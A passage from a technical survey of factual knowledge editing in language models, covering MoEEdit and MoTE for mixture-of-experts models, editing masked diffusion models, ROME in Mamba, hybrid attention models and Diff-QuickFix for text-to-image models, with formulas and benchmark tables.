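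Lu and colleagues' results are for the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the layer they chose in Qwen3-30B-A3B is close to the last of its 48. MoEEdit edits layers 3 to 7 of the same model and targets the last token of the subject. Gu and colleagues present no tracing results for those layers, so they have not shown that the site is causal, although editing there succeeds.

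### How MoEEdit writes a fact

MoEEdit starts from MEMIT's objective, with a sum over experts in each term and a penalty on the size of the update:

Σ_i ‖Σ_n g_in (W_n + Δ_n)k_in − v_i‖² + Σ_j ‖Σ_n g_jn Δ_n k_jn‖² + λ Σ_n ‖Δ_n‖²

Here i runs over the new facts and j over inputs whose outputs should stay the same. MoEEdit computes a separate null-space projection P_n for each expert, as AlphaEdit does for a single matrix, and writes the update as Δ_n = Δ̂_n P_n. The projection makes the middle term almost zero, so the method can drop it. It also limits routing shift by keeping later routers' inputs nearly unchanged for the preserved inputs.

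To avoid the huge inversion, MoEEdit updates one expert at a time and holds the others fixed. With k̃_in = P_n k_in, the best update for expert n is

Δ̂_n = (Σ_i g_in r_i k̃_inᵀ)(Σ_i g_in² k̃_in k̃_inᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where r_i is the part of the requested change that the other experts' updates have not yet made. The method goes through the active experts in random order and repeats the process several times. Because the objective has a single minimum, these passes converge on the joint solution.

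For the two experts with weights 0.75 and 0.25, suppose λ is 1, both projected keys have length 1, and the requested change is 1 in a single direction. The first pass changes the experts' outputs by 0.480 and 0.151. After the second pass, the changes are 0.462 and 0.154, which match the joint solution to three decimals. The layer's output changes by 0.38 rather than the requested 1 because the penalty limits the edit, and about 90% of that change comes from the first expert. Gu and colleagues used four passes for Qwen3 and ten for GPT-OSS.

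The experiment consisted of 1,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 50 and scored with the comparison rule. UnKE is an earlier editing method that trains a layer by gradient descent.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no edit | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
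| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no edit | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

The Qwen3 results are as good as those from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In GPT-OSS, the old object remained more likely than the new one for over half of the CounterFact paraphrases, and plain fine-tuning generalised better. This weakness varied by dataset, as MoEEdit's generalisation in GPT-OSS was 68.4% on zsRE. CounterFact paraphrases often open with an irrelevant sentence, which might cause the router to select different experts at the subject, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

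### Routing shift and a faster method

Gu and colleagues measured routing shift by comparing the experts the router picked before and after editing. Their routing similarity is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Qwen3, it was 87% to 90% with MoEEdit, 73% to 74% when they left out the projection, and 24% to 31% with fine-tuning. For a model that uses eight experts per token, 88% means roughly one replaced expert for every two tokens. The projection stabilises routing, but they report no edit scores for the experiment without it, so the experiment doesn't show how much stable routing improves the edits.

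Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, provide some evidence on this point. Their method, MoTE, starts by removing most of the cost of the joint solution. Let Ψ hold the long vectors ψ of T new facts as columns, and let R hold the requested changes. Then

RΨᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = R(ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀ

The left side requires the huge matrix inversion that led Gu and colleagues to update experts one at a time. The right side inverts only a T by T matrix, and T is 50 for a batch of 50 facts.

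MoTE also treats the down-projections of a layer as one three-dimensional block of numbers, with one slice per expert. It finds the main patterns along each dimension and restricts the update to combinations of them:

Δ_n = U_out (Σ_b u_nb G_b) U_inᵀ P_n

The matrices U_out and U_in and the numbers u_nb come from the original weights, so the editor only has to solve for the small matrices G_b. The reasoning is that experts trained together share a structure, which an update should follow. MoTE solves for G_b once, at the last edited layer, and reuses a scaled version in the earlier edited layers.

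The next table compares the methods on 1,000 CounterFact edits. The MoEEdit results come from Maksimov and colleagues' own run. The times exclude the search for the target values, so the difference in time for a complete edit is smaller.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 477 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, joint solution, reused | 94.8 | 69.7 | 83.7 | 82 |
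| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MoEEdit | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 | 469 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, joint solution, reused | 89.3 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 101 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MoTE | 94.6 | 37.6 | 81.9 | 89 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoEEdit | 93.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 717 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, joint solution, reused | 82.3 | 54.4 | 81.3 | 121 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MoTE | 89.2 | 68.4 | 75.3 | 113 |

MoTE is five to six times as fast as MoEEdit. Most of the speedup comes from solving once and reusing the result, since the joint solution without the three-dimensional structure is nearly as fast. That structure mainly improves generalisation in the two Qwen models, while somewhat reducing specificity, but it doesn't improve generalisation in GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also generalised poorly with MoEEdit in this run, even though Maksimov and colleagues edited three layers rather than the original experiment's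 one, so editing too few layers is probably not the cause.

In Qwen3, MoTE's routing similarity was only 60% to 74%, well below MoEEdit's, yet its edit scores were not far behind, so an edit can succeed even when many tokens go to different experts. MoTE still needs the null-space projection. Without it, efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all close to 50% in all three models, about what choosing randomly between the old and new objects would give. The projection may therefore help more by protecting the outputs of the edited layers than by keeping later routing stable.

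In models with a shared expert, which processes every token, fine-tuning that expert avoids the router. Yang and colleagues trained only the down-projection of the shared expert in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on 1,000 QAEdit facts. The model then gave the new answer on 96.3% of the edited questions, and its general ability score fell only from 47.1 to 45.6. Generalisation to paraphrases was 40.7%, so editing an expert that processes every token doesn't by itself make the edit carry over to new wordings.

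The largest mixture-of-experts model in these editing experiments is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and 256 experts per layer, plus a shared one. MoEEdit and MoTE both had lower efficacy and generalisation on it than on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Maksimov and colleagues gave MoEEdit only half as many passes to offset the larger number of experts, and the reduction may account for part of its decline.

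## Transfer to diffusion, state-space and image models

LLaMA, Qwen and the mixture-of-experts models all generate text from left to right and have feed-forward layers. Other designs differ more from GPT-2. Masked diffusion language models attend in both directions, Mamba has no feed-forward layers, hybrid models replace most of their attention, and text-to-image models produce images. As with the newer transformers, the site of recall, the update formulas and the success of edits may each transfer without the others. In diffusion models, the site of recall transfers much better than the success of edits.

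### Filling in masked tokens

A masked diffusion language model receives a prompt followed by a row of mask tokens, one for each token it has yet to write. It predicts all of them in one pass. The software typically keeps only the most probable prediction, leaves the other positions masked and runs the model again, repeating this until no masks remain. If the answer is "Inter Miami", "Miami" may therefore appear before "Inter". In training, the model learns to restore ordinary text in which a random share of the tokens has been masked.

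In GPT-2 XL, the last token of "Space Needle" is the first place where the model has the whole name, which is an obvious reason for recall to happen there. That reason doesn't apply to a diffusion model, where attention runs in both directions and every token of the name can attend to all the others and to the words that follow.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the site changes too. They compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of the same depth and similar size. They paired LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which was trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For causal tracing, they added noise to the subject, appended eight masks and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask.

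In all four models, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered the most lost probability at the last token of the subject, in early to middle layers. The peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Since facts that a model predicts with high confidence tend to give sharper traces, Park and Jo also compared facts with similar probabilities. For three of their nine groups, the table shows the highest average share of the lost probability recovered at that token in those layers.

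| Probability of the right answer without noise | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Part of the difference may arise because tracing restores one token at a time. If every token of a name can draw information from the whole name, restoring only the last token leaves noisy versions of the subject at the others. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) restored all of the subject's tokens together in LLaDA and recovered about 94% of the lost probability from layers 0 to 8. They masked the subject instead of adding noise, so their figure is not directly comparable with Park and Jo's, but recall in LLaDA seems to be concentrated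 in the subject's tokens as a group.

*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) traces facts across generation steps as well as layers. It reports that facts become recoverable at particular steps midway through generation, and that the hidden state, rather than a single early feed-forward layer, carries them. The conflict with the other results is smaller than it may seem, because the hidden state contains the outputs of all earlier layers, and restoring a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL either. The paper's editing method adds a low-rank correction while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to activation steering than to ROME.

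### Edits fail on longer answers

Park and Jo changed MEMIT as little as possible to edit the diffusion models. They appended one mask for each token of the new object and kept these masks in place when computing the key and the target state, because the masks can affect both in a diffusion model. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in early to middle layers. After 500 CounterFact edits in one batch, the generated answer contained the new object in 91% of cases for LLaDA and 97% for Dream, compared with 99% and 100% for the models they were paired with.

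CounterFact makes this test easy because about 98% of its new objects are a single token for LLaDA. Park and Jo therefore built a second test from KAMEL, a collection of facts with longer answers, using 200 facts for each answer length. The table shows efficacy in per cent before and after their proposed repair.

| Tokens in the new object | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, repaired | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, repaired |
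|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The drop comes from a mismatch between the search for the target hidden state and the way the model generates text. In a left-to-right model, the search scores each token of the new object after the correct earlier ones, and generation passes through the same sequence. In the adapted MEMIT, the search covers only the case where the whole answer is masked. Once the model fills in one token, the answer is only partly masked, which the search never covered.

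To isolate this effect, Park and Jo selected edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from a fully masked answer. They then filled in the correct first token. For two-token objects, this made the remaining prediction wrong in 33% of cases. For four-token objects, it made at least one remaining prediction wrong in 53%. Most failed answers contained part of the target. For example, when the new object was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", the model sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit".

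The repair includes these partly filled states in the search. At each step of gradient descent, it fills in a random number of the object's tokens at random positions and scores the model on those still masked. The update formula and the edited layers stay the same. The repair also runs a longer search, with four times as many steps for LLaDA and twice as many for Dream, which accounts for part of the gain. On four-token objects, the longer search alone raised LLaDA's efficacy from 27% to 39%. Adding the partly filled states raised it to 73%, so they account for about three quarters of the improvement.

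The same mismatch affects other methods. On four-token objects in LLaDA, the repair raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 34% to 91%, but PMET's only from 57% to 67%. PMET also optimises an attention output that it then discards, which may limit how much a better search can help. The problem also appeared in three other diffusion models, including the small DiffuGPT, where the repair raised efficacy from 13% to only 37%. Even with the repaired MEMIT, LLaDA gave a four-token object for only 36% of rephrased prompts, up from 14%.

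### Keys that depend on the question

In GPT-2 XL, the key for "Space Needle" cannot depend on the words after the name. Guo and colleagues found that in a diffusion model it does depend on them, from the first layer onwards.

In LLaDA, restoring the first attention layer's output at the subject recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the next eight feed-forward layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When, in the first layer, the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation's words, that layer kept 84% of its effect. This result alone is hard to interpret, because masking the subject leaves the relation's words visible in the corrupted run too.

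Guo and colleagues found clearer evidence in a retrieval experiment. They used the hidden state at a subject's name in a question to search for the matching fact among short texts, with four facts about each subject. When they removed what the first attention layer had passed from the relation's words to the subject, the search still found the right subject every time, but it picked among the four facts only at chance level. Substituting the words of another relation shifted the choice towards that relation.

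An edit fitted to one sentence may therefore not match the key that a rephrasing produces. To address this, Guo and colleagues create several versions of the sentence, with different parts of the relation masked. They average the keys and search for one value that works for every version. On CounterFact, this raised generalisation from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream. Specificity rose from 57.1% to 73.7% in LLaDA and fell slightly in Dream, from 74.5% to 73.0%.

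With bidirectional attention, an editor can also edit a fact in reverse. For "The Space Needle is in Paris", it can mask the subject, read the key at "Paris" and look for a value that restores "Space Needle". Guo and colleagues tested this on BAKE, a data set with questions that start from the object.

| Edit | LLaDA, reverse questions | Dream, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 20.3 |
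| Forward only | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Forward and reverse, several masked versions | 63.2 | 83.6 |

A forward edit has no effect on reverse questions, even in a model that can attend in both directions, because the keys for those questions barely match the edited key. For reverse questions in LLaDA, the factor f from the ROME derivation averaged 0.08 after a forward edit, 0.56 after the editor also wrote the reverse fact, and 0.61 with several masked versions.

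A reverse edit risks affecting unrelated prompts when the object is common, since many prompts mention Paris and few of them are about the Space Needle. The average f for neighbouring subjects on CounterFact was only 0.03, but those were all forward edits, so the figure doesn't rule out this risk.

Open-ended questions are still hard for both models. LLaDA gave at least partly correct answers after the edit to 32.5% of 2,272 QAEdit questions that each model had answered wrongly before it, and Dream to 44.6%. Adding Park and Jo's partly filled states raised LLaDA's overall score, which gives half credit for partly correct answers, from 0.25 to 0.43. One of the two repairs evidently fixes how the model retrieves the fact from a question, and the other fixes how it writes out the answer.

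### Mamba has no feed-forward layers

Mamba is a state-space model. It predicts the next token from the earlier ones, as GPT does, but has no attention. It summarises the preceding text in a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied the version with 2.8 billion weights. Each layer consists of a single kind of block, which computes, with normalisation left out:

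a = W_a h_prev

s = SSM(σ(conv(a)))

g = σ(W_g h_prev)

h = h_prev + W_o (s ⊙ g)

W_a turns the hidden state into a vector twice as long. The convolution conv mixes this vector with those of the three previous tokens, and SSM combines the result with the running summary of the text to produce s. This path takes the place of attention. W_g produces a gate g, which scales each entry of s up or down. W_o then maps the product back to the length of the hidden state.

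Sen Sharma and colleagues traced recall in Mamba by replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, for example swapping Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about sport. Across 400 facts, restoring a hidden state worked best at the same two sites as in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject in early to middle layers and the last token of the prompt in late layers. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL's feed-forward outputs, swapping subjects made the peak at the earlier site barely visible. Its appearance in Mamba under the same kind of swap is therefore fairly strong evidence that Mamba also gathers information at the subject's last token.

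The parts of a Mamba block are less specialized than those of a transformer layer. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, the feed-forward outputs matter only at the early site. No vector in Mamba has a strong effect at the early site alone. The output of W_o matters at both sites, and s matters only at the late one. The gate g matters more at the early site, but its effect is very weak.

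Sen Sharma and colleagues also restored a hidden state at the subject while fixing one part of the block to its values from the run with the swapped subject. Up to about layer 27, fixing the output of W_o weakened the effect of the restoration most, followed by fixing g and then s. Fixing the output of W_o also removes the contributions of s and g, so the structure of the block partly explains this order.

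Facts also appear to move through Mamba in much the same order as through GPT. In early to middle layers, replacing what the non-subject tokens pass on with an average lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Doing the same to the subject's tokens mattered in the first layers, where the model assembles the name, and again in layers 43 to 48. This method is coarser than blocking attention because it cuts a token off from all later tokens at once.

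They then applied ROME to each of the three matrices at every layer, using the first 2,000 CounterFact records, and to the down-projection of Pythia-2.8b. Editing any of the three matrices could achieve high overall scores across a range of early to middle layers. Edits to W_o gave the best results. They had good generalisation and specificity over a range of layers, as did edits to the down-projection in Pythia. Edits to W_a in early layers generalised poorly, while edits to W_g failed abruptly at some middle layers. For both W_g and W_o, generalisation dropped after about layer 43, just before the model moves information about the subject to the end of the prompt.

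### Any matrix can serve as the memory

ROME works in Mamba, a state-space model, because its rank-one update can be computed for any weight matrix, regardless of where the matrix is in the network or whether it stored the old fact.

A good edit also needs a key that identifies the subject and later layers that can use the new output. Mamba makes the second condition unusually easy to isolate because W_a and W_g receive the same hidden state, and so have the same keys and the same factor f for every prompt. Any difference between their results must come from how the model uses their outputs.

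It is hard to write a fact into a gate because the gate can only scale what is already in s. Suppose s is (2, 0) and an edit changes g from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 3). The product changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), so the large change to the second entry of g has no effect. This may contribute to the sudden failures of edits to W_g. W_o doesn't have this restriction because its output goes directly into the hidden state. Its keys are also twice as long as those of W_a and W_g, which may make it easier to separate one subject from another.

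Successful edits therefore do not support the idea that feed-forward layers are special. Evidence for it has to come from the tracing and freezing experiments in transformers, and Mamba recalls facts without a separate feed-forward layer. In Mamba's blocks, W_o combines the roles of a transformer's down-projection and attention output matrix.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that recall happens at the end of the subject's name because models process text from left to right, and this is the first point where recognising the subject is both possible and useful. Later results from diffusion models suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Dream could have inherited the recall site from Qwen2.5, but LLaDA was trained from scratch with bidirectional attention, and edits to it also work best at the last subject token.

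### Hybrids of linear and full attention

Hybrid language models combine full attention with layers that, like Mamba's, keep a running state of fixed size. In Qwen3.5, three of these layers, which use linear attention, precede each full-attention layer. Every layer still has a feed-forward part, so an editor can apply the ordinary formulas to its down-projection. Edits can succeed in a hybrid, since ROME edited Qwen3.5-9B in the chat test described earlier, but that test did not show where the model stores its facts.

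In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied depth in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B by writing 19,086 zsRE facts into one third of its 24 layers at a time. They used low-rank fine-tuning instead of a closed-form update, and changed the attention and linear-attention matrices instead of the feed-forward ones.

| Layers | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
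| 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |

The middle layers offer the best balance, much as they do for ROME in GPT-2 XL. But the training loss included the prompts used to measure specificity, so the specificity scores are too high to compare with other editors' results. Shi and colleagues also tested each fact immediately after writing it, so the results don't show how many of the earlier facts survived.

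Other work on hybrids concerns facts stated in the prompt. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B process a text, then kept only the stored attention vectors or only the running state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items from the text when they had only the attention vectors, but accuracy fell to zero when they had only the running state. The running state carried instructions about style, preserving 70% to 80% of the models' accuracy at answering in the requested language, compared with about 1% for the attention vectors.

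The linear-attention layers still help with lookup. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a short dictionary and a question about one of its entries. They replaced the output of three linear-attention layers at the last token with the output from a prompt about another entry. The model answered for that other entry in 97% to 99% of cases, because these layers supply the query that the next full-attention layer uses.

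None of these experiments edits a stored fact, but they suggest what an edit would depend on. A new value written at the end of "Space Needle" has to reach the end of the prompt. If stored facts travel the way items in the prompt do, full attention would carry the value there, and the linear layers before it would determine which property of the Space Needle full attention retrieves. Researchers could check this by editing a hybrid model and then removing either the full-attention channel or the linear-layer channel.

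### Text-to-image models

Stable Diffusion generates pictures with two networks. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, and the UNet starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to both networks in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They added noise to the words for an object, style, colour or action, such as "Van Gogh", and restored one layer at a time. They measured the effect with an automatic score for how well the picture fits its caption, instead of the probability of the right answer.

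In the UNet, the effects were spread over many of its 70 layers and differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, actions or colours, while a cross-attention layer in the middle mattered only for actions. The text encoder is much like a small GPT, with twelve blocks that have feed-forward layers and left-to-right attention. Only one state in it had a causal effect, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. The site in language models is at the same token, but in a different layer and a different type of layer.

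This may be because the encoder only has to pass on which painter the caption names, not produce a fact about Van Gogh as a language model does. Restoring the first attention layer gives the later layers the painter's identity again, and they can process it as usual. As with early attention in Qwen, a strong effect there is weak evidence that the layer stores what a Van Gogh painting looks like. The UNet's more scattered traces fit the view that much of the visual knowledge is stored there.

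The site is still useful for editing. Basu and colleagues' method, Diff-QuickFix, edits the text encoder in less than a second with a closed-form update. They used it to remove artists' styles and trademarked objects and to update outdated knowledge. They report results comparable to fine-tuning, at about a thousand times the speed. But if the encoder mainly identifies the subject, removing a style this way changes what the artist's name refers to and leaves the UNet able to produce the style. A caption that describes the style without naming the artist might still produce it.

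Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, pose the opposite problem. When a user shows a photograph of the Space Needle and asks which city it is in, the prompt contains no name and therefore no last subject token. An edit written at the name can work only if the model turns the picture into a key similar to the name's before the edited layer, as with a prompt that only describes its subject.
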